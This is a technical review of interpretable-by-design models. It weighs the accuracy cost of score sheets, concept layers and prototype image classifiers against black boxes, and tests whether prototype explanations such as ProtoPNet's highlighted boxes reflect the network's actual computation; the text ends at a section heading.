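# Interpretable-by-design classifiers and agents: what they cost in capability and whether their explanations are faithful

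## What does it mean to build a model to be read, and what would count as a cost?

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning system that computes its decisions from parts a person can read. In most current systems, engineers instead train a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, purely for performance. Researchers call such a network a black box because nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave one answer rather than another. They can use a separate method after training to try to explain a decision, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Interpretability by design restricts the model before training ends, so that the explanation and the calculation are the same.

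Restricting a model so that people can read it may make it less capable, and the resulting explanation may still misdescribe how the model works. These problems are connected because a model can avoid losing capability by relying on information that nobody reads.

### A loan refusal, explained and computed

Suppose a bank uses a black box to decide who gets a loan, and a rejected applicant receives a letter attributing the decision to factors A and B. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, use this case to show how a post-hoc explanation can mislead, because the model may have refused the loan for other reasons and the applicant cannot check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box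 redundant, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Matching the black box's answers is also not enough to make an explanation faithful, since a second model can reach the same answers from different variables.

The readable alternative is a score sheet. Using data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues fitted one with 11 features of a person's credit history. Each feature contributes points, and the total translates into a risk of default. The decision depends only on that total, so the applicant can check it by adding up the points.

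Each number in a table of loan data has a meaning, but the individual pixels of a photograph do not, so a short list of important pixels would not explain a prediction. Readable image models therefore begin with an encoder, which turns the image into internal features and is not itself built to be read, and place the readable layer after it. That layer may hold prototypes, which are stored training examples, or parts of them, that the model compares with new inputs. In Rudin's illustration, a network compares regions of a bird photograph with the stored head, throat and feathers of a clay-colored sparrow, then adds up the weighted similarities as evidence for that species. The layer may instead hold concepts, which are properties with human names, such as "red beak", each with its own variable in the model. A concept bottleneck is a layer of concept values through which the designers intend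 every prediction to pass.

An agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints one readable policy in full. The policy steers a simulated car by computing three scores from the car's position and speed and taking the action with the highest score.

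### The dispute over a trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". Many people agreed. In 2016 DARPA, the American defense research agency, advertised its explainable-AI program with a chart on which performance fell as explainability rose. Rudin (2025) quotes and disputes Breiman's claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She points out that DARPA's chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and she calls the supposedly necessary trade-off a myth.

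Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. On the FICO data, she and her colleagues compared seven types of model, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and each figure varied by about two percentage points between test samples. A readable model that combines a few small score sheets scored highest, and a decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the contest's organizers did not expect a readable model to be as accurate as a black box.

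Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and the Rashomon set is the collection of models whose performance comes close to the best. If that set is large and varied, some of its members are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) formalizes the argument. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance $\delta$ of it. If $k$ non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the set of good complicated models, each ball contains a simple model, so at least $k$ simple models perform well too.

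Large Rashomon sets tend to come from noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Noise makes a complicated model likely to overfit its training sample. An analyst who notices this moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of candidates comes close to the best. Rudin acknowledges that the argument requires both noise and a simple class that can imitate the complicated one. When a complicated function determines every label without noise, the set of good models can be tiny. She grants that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and she classes both as non-noisy.

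Language seems to fit that label poorly, since many words can follow the same sentence. It lacks the other requirement, a known class of simple models that performs anywhere near as well as a large network. Rudin's group is more hopeful about vision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the many-good-models argument to deep image networks, on the grounds that networks reasoning from stored cases had matched unconstrained ones. That claim depends on the accuracy figures for prototype networks.

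The opposing view begins from the constraint itself. If designers forbid some of the models that training could otherwise have chosen, surely they can only lose. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out how much of this is true. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the classifiers under consideration, $\mathcal{H}_I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $R^\star$ the lowest error rate that any member of a set achieves. Because $\mathcal{H}_I$ lies inside $\mathcal{H}$,

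$$R^\star(\mathcal{H}) \le R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I).$$

Requiring a model to be readable restricts the set of candidate models, so it can never lower the best achievable error, $R^\star$, though it may leave it unchanged. But training on a finite sample rarely finds the best candidate. The trained model's error is $R^\star$ plus an estimation error that comes from the limits of the sample, and a smaller set of candidates often reduces the estimation error. With moderate data, the readable model can therefore be more accurate. With far more data than the larger set needs, that advantage fades and any increase in $R^\star$ remains. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where none of the accurate models is interpretable.

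Rudin and her opponents are thus mostly right about different problems. Her case is strong for credit scores and criminal records. It gives little reason to expect that a language model could be made readable without losing capability, and the general theorem does not quantify that loss.

### Five forms the cost can take

The capability tax is what a readable design loses against a comparable black box. It can appear as

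- lower accuracy or reward on the same task,
- more compute to reach the same loss (the prediction error that training minimizes),
- labels and human effort,
- tasks that the design cannot attempt,
- added parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

"Comparable" carries much of the weight in that definition, because a badly chosen baseline can hide any of the five, or invent one.

The measured loss in accuracy or reward from using a readable model depends on which models are compared. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are inaccurate. The opposite mistake is to choose a weak black box, which can hide a loss. Kohler and colleagues trained several kinds of small policies, including decision trees and small neural networks, to imitate expert networks. On Atari games, the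 trees tended to beat the other imitators, including the small networks, so that comparison alone would show no loss in reward. But the imitators as a group fell short of the experts on Atari and on simulated robots, though they almost always matched them on simple control tasks.

Requiring a model to be readable can increase the computation needed to train it without reducing its accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give a theoretical example in which the rule to be learned consists of three groups of conditions joined by "or". Finding a good rule in that short form is infeasible in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. If the learner may instead write the same rule as a long list of conditions joined by "and", an efficient method exists. The two forms classify identically, so the only disadvantage of the readable one is that it is harder to find.

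OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured penalty of this kind. The team trained small language models in which most connections are exactly zero, so that a person can trace the few that matter for a given task. At equal loss, the part of the network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable capability. The team attributes part of this to immature methods but thinks such networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the extra compute as a drawback of the method.

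Benchmark scores seldom account for the labels and expert time that readable models require. Rudin concedes that these models take domain knowledge and hard optimization, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is harder to apply to language models. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer. To train it, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) had to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Their formula for training compute counts the operations of the network and its concept layer but leaves out the labeling.

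Comparing models only on tasks that a readable design can attempt hides what the design can't do. Gao and colleagues evaluated their models on 20 simple Python problems, each with two possible completions, so their results don't show whether the approach could handle harder work. In their Atari experiments, Kohler and colleagues supplied lists of objects instead of the screen's pixels, so the readable policy didn't have to identify objects from the image, as an agent that plays from pixels does.

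Parameter counts are easy to misread. The concept layer of Madsen and colleagues makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but about 4% of one with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The share shrinks because the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the network grows. If describing a more capable model required more concepts, the share would fall more slowly, or not at all.

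A good score on all five counts can still be misleading if the model has a residual channel, which carries unnamed information around or alongside the readable layer. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs that add such channels to preserve performance, but whose explanations match the computation less closely as a result. A hybrid may perform nearly as well as a black box because part of its computation is still unreadable.

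### When is an explanation faithful?

Madsen and colleagues offer a definition precise enough to test. For them a concept has two halves: a variable $z_c$ that the model computes with, and a card $m_c$ that describes the variable to a person. Their model gives each candidate output word $y$ a score $\ell_y$, and the explanation divides the score into contributions,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

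where $\phi_c(y)$ is the part due to concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training secures five conditions.

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention will do. If someone changes a variable by hand, the predicted change in the score and the observed change differ by no more than a set tolerance, $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$.
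3. Validity: the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. Blanking out a word tests little if the model never met blanks in training, because its response is then a guess about unfamiliar input.
4. Interpretation: the card correctly describes what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the named variables account for at least a set fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder openly.

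Causal faithfulness consists of nativeness, agreement and validity, and means that the variables behave as described in the explanation. Semantic faithfulness consists of interpretation and coverage, and means that the human description is true of the variables and accounts for enough of the output to be useful.

Post-hoc methods can fail to identify what causes a network's output. One common method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal features. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it.

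A readable design can pass the causal conditions but fail the semantic ones. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable is named "sports" but also encodes hidden information about gender. Suppose it adds 2 points to the score of some word. Setting the variable to zero lowers the score by exactly 2, as the explanation predicted. The variable is native to the model and the intervention may be valid, but the name is still incomplete. An auditor who looks for the influence of gender finds only "sports" on the list, and an editor who reduces the "sports" variable changes the treatment of gender without knowing it. Researchers use the term "leakage" for cases where a concept variable carries information beyond what its name describes.

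The causal conditions are also easier to build in. When a model simply adds up its concept contributions, nativeness and exact agreement follow from the algebra. The algebra does not guarantee that the concepts are named correctly. It does not guarantee coverage either, because the equation for $\ell_y$ still holds when $\rho(y)$ accounts for nearly all of $\ell_y$, and the designers choose the threshold $\zeta$. Rudin claims nativeness when she writes that a prototype network's explanations are its actual computations. The architecture alone cannot settle the question of interpretation, which is whether the network finds a patch of feathers similar to a stored patch for the reasons a birdwatcher would.

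## How does a prototype classifier decide, and how accurate is it?

Rudin's sparrow example comes from ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and used it to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB, a standard set of labeled photographs. Most later papers on prototype classifiers also report accuracy on CUB, so we can compare how much accuracy each design loses in exchange for interpretability.

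### From photograph to score

An encoder first turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell, or patch, holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe roughly one region of the picture. Chen and colleagues took their encoders from image networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on birds.

A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a patch, so the network can measure how far apart the two are. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. For every prototype, it computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 patches and converts that distance into a similarity,

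$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when patch and prototype are identical. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match has a similarity of about 9.2, and the similarity falls toward zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the highest of a prototype's 49 similarities. This value reflects whether something like the stored red head appears in the picture, but not where or how often. Each species has a weight for every prototype, and its score is the weighted sum of these highest similarities.

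Two species with one prototype each are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the patch closest to the sparrow prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.1, and the patch closest to the warbler prototype lies at a squared distance of 1. The similarities are about 2.40 and 0.69. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species, so the scores are

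$$\text{sparrow: } 1(2.40) - 0.5(0.69) \approx 2.05, \qquad \text{warbler: } 1(0.69) - 0.5(2.40) \approx -0.51.$$

The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the sparrow a probability of about 93%. A person can check every step except the distances of 0.1 and 1, which come from an encoder that no one has interpreted. For this reason, *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) calls its own deep prototype classifiers only partially interpretable.

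### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together and holds the final weights at 1 and −0.5. For training photograph $i$, let $a_i$ be the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own species, and let $b_i$ be the smallest squared distance to any prototype of another species. With $n$ photographs, training minimizes

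$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i \;-\; \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalizes wrong answers and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the other terms. The $a_i$ term, called the cluster cost, pulls at least one patch of each photograph toward a prototype of the right species. The $b_i$ term, the separation cost, pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong species. Without it, a prototype could settle on something that many birds share, such as a plain brown wing, which would be poor evidence for any of them. The only labels this requires are the species names, so ProtoPNet avoids the enormous labeling effort that went into Steerling-8B.

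The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species. Before this, a prototype is a point in the encoder's feature space and may not match any real bird. Afterward, the network can display the photograph the patch came from. To decide which rectangle to show, Chen and colleagues enlarge the prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw a box around the top 5% of values. Later researchers tested whether that box contains what actually raised the score.

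Moving the prototypes could spoil the accuracy that the first stage achieved. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct answer unchanged if the prototypes move only a short way and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. If $m'$ is the number of prototypes per species and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, governs how far they may move, then projection can lower the right score or raise a wrong one by at most

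$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and a lead of $2\Delta$ is safe. This is a loose guarantee. The product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead has to be nearly 14 points, and the proof assumes weights of 0 where training starts with −0.5. Measurement is more reassuring. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta, van Bree and Seifert tested the same replacement in a later design, ProtoTree. Average accuracy was 82.19% before it and 82.20% after it, because training had already left the prototypes almost on top of real patches.

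The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights toward zero. Each species' score then depends almost entirely on the bird's resemblance to that species' prototypes rather than to those of other species. In the two-species example, setting those weights to zero changes the scores to 2.40 and 0.69 and lowers the sparrow's probability to about 85%.

### The same encoder with and without prototypes

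A fair baseline for ProtoPNet is the same encoder without the prototype layer, trained on the same pictures. Chen and colleagues compared the two for six encoders, with three runs each, on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Encoder | CUB accuracy with prototypes (%) | Without prototypes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
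| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest encoders and lowered it for the other four. The best classifier with prototypes reached 80.2%, about two points below the best one without them, at 82.3%.

Chen and colleagues then added up the scores of three ProtoPNets built on different encoders. The combination reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, close to the 85.1% of a single strong black box of the time. On uncropped photographs, another three ProtoPNets reached 80.8% together, compared with 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% individually. But combining black boxes usually makes them more accurate too, and the paper includes no combination of the same encoders without prototypes, so it remains unclear whether using prototypes still reduced accuracy.

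The combined model is also harder to read. Chen and colleagues argue that it keeps its interpretable form, because adding three scoring sheets gives one longer scoring sheet. The algebra is correct, but the longer sheet has 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. Its similarities also come from three encoders, each with its own feature space, so a person who has worked out what one encoder treats as alike must start again with the next.

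### Better encoders and better tuning

ProtoTree shortens the explanation by arranging prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point checks for one prototype and sends the photograph left or right. A single tree needs about 202 prototypes and reaches any prediction in at most nine steps. Its accuracy on CUB is 82.2%, compared with the 79.2% that Nauta, van Bree and Seifert list for ProtoPNet, but the tree itself may account for little of the difference because the two models used different encoders. The ProtoPNet figure came from a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, while ProtoTree used the larger ResNet-50, trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs much closer to the task. Five trees combined reached 87.2%, in the range of the best black boxes in the same comparison, but needed up to 45 steps per prediction.

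Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, examined what had driven such gains. They kept ProtoPNet's original design, replaced distance with cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers) and ran an automated search over training settings. On uncropped photographs, the version with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 reached 74.4% and the version with an iNaturalist-trained ResNet-50 reached 86.4%, a 12-point difference between models with the same kind of readable layer. The ResNet-50 version reached 87.0% when it was selected by test score, which is in effect how papers without a separate validation set select their models. That put it above the more elaborate successors in the comparison. Willard, Mokel and colleagues conclude that researchers may have credited new methods with gains that came from tuning.

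Poor tuning lowers accuracy by just as much. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) retrained several designs on CUB under conditions it calls suboptimal. ProtoPNet reached 70.2% accuracy, and PIP-Net, a later design, reached 74.0%, about ten points below its best published figure.

PIP-Net's apparent loss of accuracy depends heavily on which black box it is compared with. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) lets species share prototypes and allows only positive evidence, so a typical prediction involves about ten prototypes, four of them for the winning species. Its accuracy on CUB was 82.0% with ResNet-50 and 84.3% with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The paper reports no black box on CUB, but two later teams trained one with ConvNeXt-Tiny. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 88.4%, which would make PIP-Net's loss about four points,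 while *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 84.2%, which would mean no loss. *PIP-Net* does include a comparison on PartImageNet, a set of 158 kinds of object, where PIP-Net scored 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%, though Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net much for that task.

### The strongest recent classifiers

Three designs from 2025 and 2026 can be compared in accuracy with a black-box model that uses the same type of encoder. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) added a prototype layer called ProtoFM to DINOv2, a large general-purpose encoder, without changing the encoder itself. ProtoQuant groups an encoder's patches around a fixed list of typical patches and scores each species by which of these appear. OPAL reserves five fixed directions in feature space for each species and trains the encoder to line up with them. These directions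 are its prototypes, so they aren't training patches, but the model can show the regions that match each direction. The table adds the tuned ProtoPNet for comparison.

| Model | Encoder | Readable, CUB (%) | Black box, CUB (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 86.4 | 78.7 | Willard and colleagues |
| ProtoFM | DINOv2 ViT-B | 86.3 | 89.6 | Turbé and colleagues |
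| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 84.5 | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 | Janusz and colleagues |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 72.6 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | EfficientNet-V2 L | 86.9 | 84.1 | Carretero and colleagues |

The accuracies in the black-box column vary more than the gaps do, with a plain ResNet-50 scoring anywhere from 72.6% to 84.5%. Cropping and earlier training account for some of this, but it is still suspicious that readable models win by wide margins only where the black box is weak. The automated search by Willard and colleagues covered three prototype designs and no black box. Carretero and colleagues gave every model the same 30 passes through the data, and their ordinary ConvNeXt scored lower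 on CUB in its larger versions: 84.2% for Tiny, 81.7% for Small and 82.1% for Base. Larger versions of an encoder normally do at least as well, so these baselines were probably not close to their best.

Part of OPAL's advantage also comes from its fixed directions, which have little to do with interpretability. When Carretero and colleagues kept these directions but removed the two components that make prototypes compete for regions and tie each prototype to a single spot in the image, the model still scored 85.0% on CUB, above the 84.2% baseline. A black-box model could use the same directions and get most of the gain.

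ProtoQuant and ProtoFM lose little accuracy compared with stronger black boxes. On CUB, ProtoQuant loses between zero and two points, and ProtoFM loses 3.3 against a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. Janusz and colleagues also tested ProtoQuant on ImageNet, which earlier researchers had mostly avoided with prototype classifiers. It lost 3.0 points with ResNet-50, 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with a ViT-B/16 encoder. InfoDisent, an older design, lost 13 with ResNet-50.

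Results on other images are mixed. On car models, ProtoFM beat the linear classifier by 92.4% to 88.2%, but it also trains an extra layer that the linear classifier lacks, so the prototypes may not be the reason. On chest X-rays, it scored 86.1 to the linear classifier's 88.4 on a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Rudin hoped that her argument about many good models would extend to images. The results support this fairly well for recognizing birds, cars and everyday objects, where prototype classifiers typically lose perhaps one to three points.

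That estimate doesn't limit how many prototypes the readable model can use. When Janusz and colleagues allowed each species only ten, ProtoQuant's accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, so a model with a scoring sheet of manageable length is a little over two points less accurate than the black box. Willard and colleagues lost less accuracy by including prototype quality in their search. One model with 253 prototypes scored 86.2%, against 86.4% for the best model from a search for accuracy alone. A short scoring sheet can still mislead if the model behind it uses many prototypes. Turbé and colleagues point out that most scoring sheets show three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the final score.

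Training an encoder for accuracy can also make the prototypes match object parts less well. According to *DisParQ* (2026), Janusz and colleagues first trained ProtoQuant's encoder to classify the target images, although they emphasize that ProtoQuant itself leaves the encoder unchanged. *DisParQ* repeats the procedure on PartImageNet with and without this preliminary training. The training raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the encoder's features from 85.2% to 89.1%, but it reduced the overlap between the regions ProtoQuant picked out and the labeled object parts from 33.7% to 9.3%.

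## Do prototype explanations match what the network computed?

ProtoPNet explains a classification by drawing a box on the new photograph and showing the stored patch that the boxed part resembles. Most readers will conclude that the pixels in the box produced the similarity score, and that the network matched the boxed part to the patch for the reasons a person would. The explanation lacks causal faithfulness if other pixels produced the score. It lacks semantic faithfulness if the boxed pixels produced the score, but the network matched them on a property that nobody would guess from the pictures.

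Both faults arise before the model adds up its evidence. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) mainly criticize the box. They found little wrong with the final weighted sum, objecting only to the logarithm in the similarity formula, which they removed.

### What the box leaves out

Each patch in the feature map has a row and a column that correspond to a square of the photograph, but pixels outside that square can also affect the patch. The encoder computes the patch through many layers, each combining neighboring values from the one before, so the area of the photograph that can influence the patch, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the receptive field for a ResNet-50 as 427 by 427 pixels. ProtoPNet's bird photographs usually measure only 224 by 224, so nearly the whole photograph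 can affect every patch.

The box comes from the enlarged similarity grid, so it shows the best-matching patch's position in that grid. The pixels that influenced that patch may be elsewhere in the image.

Wolf and colleagues prove this with a two-layer network. Its input is a three-by-three-pixel image that is all zeros except for a 1 in the top left corner. The first layer moves every value one step down and to the right, which puts the 1 in the center. The second layer makes the same move but keeps only every other position, so its two-by-two output has the 1 in the bottom right corner. Enlarging that output highlights the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that mattered is at the top left.

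The example shows that the box is not guaranteed to mark the pixels the network used. A trained bird classifier might still rely mostly on pixels near the box, so the size of the error has to be measured.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, used the CUB bird photographs to test whether pixels outside the highlighted region affect a prototype's similarity score. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map, twice the share that Chen and colleagues used. They left the pixels in the box unchanged and altered the others in 40 small steps to lower the similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would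 have no effect on it.

In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 encoder, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, the box moved, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. Because similarity is a logarithm, a fall of that size from 4 to 3.05 means that the squared distance between patch and prototype more than doubled, from about 0.019 to 0.050. These figures come from a deliberate search for harmful changes, so they show how far pixels outside the box can move the score, and the influence of those pixels on ordinary photographs may be smaller.

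Sacha and colleagues also tried to repair the fault through training. They passed each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box blanked out, and penalized any difference between the two similarity maps. They combined this alignment penalty with masking, which covers random rectangles of the training photographs with gray or noise. The table gives the results for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two related designs, TesNet and ProtoPool. TesNet projects patches onto prototypes instead of measuring distances, and ProtoPool learns which prototypes each species should use. Each cell shows the result for the original model, then for the best repaired version. The shift of the box is the percentage by which the old and new boxes fail to overlap.

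| Design | Fall in similarity (%) | Shift of the box (%) | Accuracy, unaltered photographs (%) | Accuracy, altered outside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 → 1.7 | 24.0 → 8.5 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 → 0.1 | 16.0 → 9.0 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 → 8.4 | 31.8 → 30.0 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 → 1.7 | 27.7 → 20.7 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

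The full repair leaves ProtoPNet's accuracy about where it started because the gain from masking offsets a loss from the alignment penalty. Masking alone raised accuracy to 78.6% and reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0%. Adding the alignment penalty at full strength made the box more faithful, reducing the fall to 1.7%, but lowered accuracy to 76.5%. ProtoTree lost ten points of accuracy at the same strength, and its entry in the table uses a weaker penalty. The extra pass through the network also lengthens training by about 40%.

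The repaired encoder has the same receptive field as before, so it can still use distant pixels. Training discourages this, but the training hardly helped for ProtoPool.

### Tracing the score back to single pixels

Wolf and colleagues left the encoder's habits alone and replaced the picture. Their method, ProtoPFaith, assigns every pixel a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Let $P$ be the set of all pixels, and let $f(S)$ be the distance to the prototype when the network receives only the pixels in $S$, with a neutral value in place of the rest. The contribution of pixel $i$ is

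$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

This is the average change in distance when pixel $i$ appears, over every order in which the pixels could appear. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B. The distance is 1.0 with both hidden, 0.4 with only A visible, 0.8 with only B visible, and 0.1 with both visible. Adding A lowers the distance by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes after B, so its contribution is the average, −0.65. The same calculation gives −0.25 for B. The two contributions add to −0.9, the total change in distance.

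The values in ProtoPNet's own map do not add up to the distance they are supposed to explain. The map can also give a high value to a pixel that had no effect, as the two-layer example shows. Keeping only the top few percent of values discards pixels that did have an effect.

Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on the training images from which the prototypes came, where the distance is zero by definition. They deleted pixels in each map's order of importance and recorded how quickly the distance grew. A more negative score means faster growth and thus a better map. For birds, with a ResNeXt-50 encoder, ProtoPNet's maps scored −0.000446 and the Shapley maps −3.72. For dog breeds the scores were −0.00177 and −1.85, and for chest X-rays −0.00136 and −8.82.

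The gap of more than a thousandfold somewhat overstates the difference. The test closely resembles the calculation of Shapley values, one of the competing methods, which also measures the effect of removing pixels. ProtoPNet's maps are enlarged from a 7-by-7 grid and do not distinguish an informative pixel from its neighbors, which puts them at a disadvantage when pixels are removed one at a time. Photographs with deleted pixels also differ from anything in the training data, so the test may not meet the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. Still, if ProtoPNet's maps did locate the cause of the score, deleting their highest-ranked pixels should have had more effect than it did.

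The better maps show that a prototype usually draws on most of the image, so no small crop can represent it. Wolf and colleagues concede that their explanations are harder to interpret, and each one takes about 90 minutes to compute on a high-end graphics processor. They do not report how removing the logarithm affects accuracy. ProtoPFaith is also a post-hoc method. The prototype design was meant to make such methods unnecessary, but its encoder still needs the same kind of outside analysis as any black box.

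### Encoders that see only small patches

Djoumessi and colleagues removed the cause of the misplaced box. Their Proto-BagNet uses BagNet, an encoder in which each patch depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a box of that size around the matching location always contains every pixel that contributed to the match. ProtoPNet's usual way of drawing the box would still mislead here, because on retinal scans it produced a rectangle around the entire retina for both models.

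The scans came from healthy people and from patients with drusen, small deposits under the retina. Proto-BagNet has ten prototypes, five for each diagnosis, and each prototype's score is the average of its five best matches in the scan. To test whether the matching regions were enough for the diagnosis, Djoumessi and colleagues blanked out the rest of every test scan. The model's ability to rank diseased scans above healthy ones changed by only 0.0002 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they also blanked out the regions that matched disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

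The regions also made medical sense most of the time. An ophthalmologist could describe what each of the five disease prototypes showed, for example "typical drusen". On 40 test scans that an ophthalmologist had marked by hand, 84% of the regions that matched disease prototypes contained drusen.

Proto-BagNet's accuracy was 96.8%, against 99.8% for ProtoPNet and 99.4% for a plain ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues describe these figures as comparable, but on a test set of 498 scans, Proto-BagNet made about 16 errors, ProtoPNet about 1 and ResNet-50 about 3. Nearly all of Proto-BagNet's errors were missed disease. It overlooked about 15 of the 248 diseased scans, and ProtoPNet overlooked one. A BagNet without prototypes made about 6 errors, so the small receptive field explains only a few of the extra ones. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other changes, including a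 penalty that keeps the similarity maps sparse, compete with accuracy.

Drusen suit this design because they fit inside a 33-pixel square. A small receptive field lowers accuracy more for birds, whose recognition may depend on how their parts relate to one another. In the supplementary material for *HIVE*, a study of how people use visual explanations, a BagNet without prototypes reached 74.2% on CUB, compared with 81.0% for a ResNet-50.

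### Matches that no person would make

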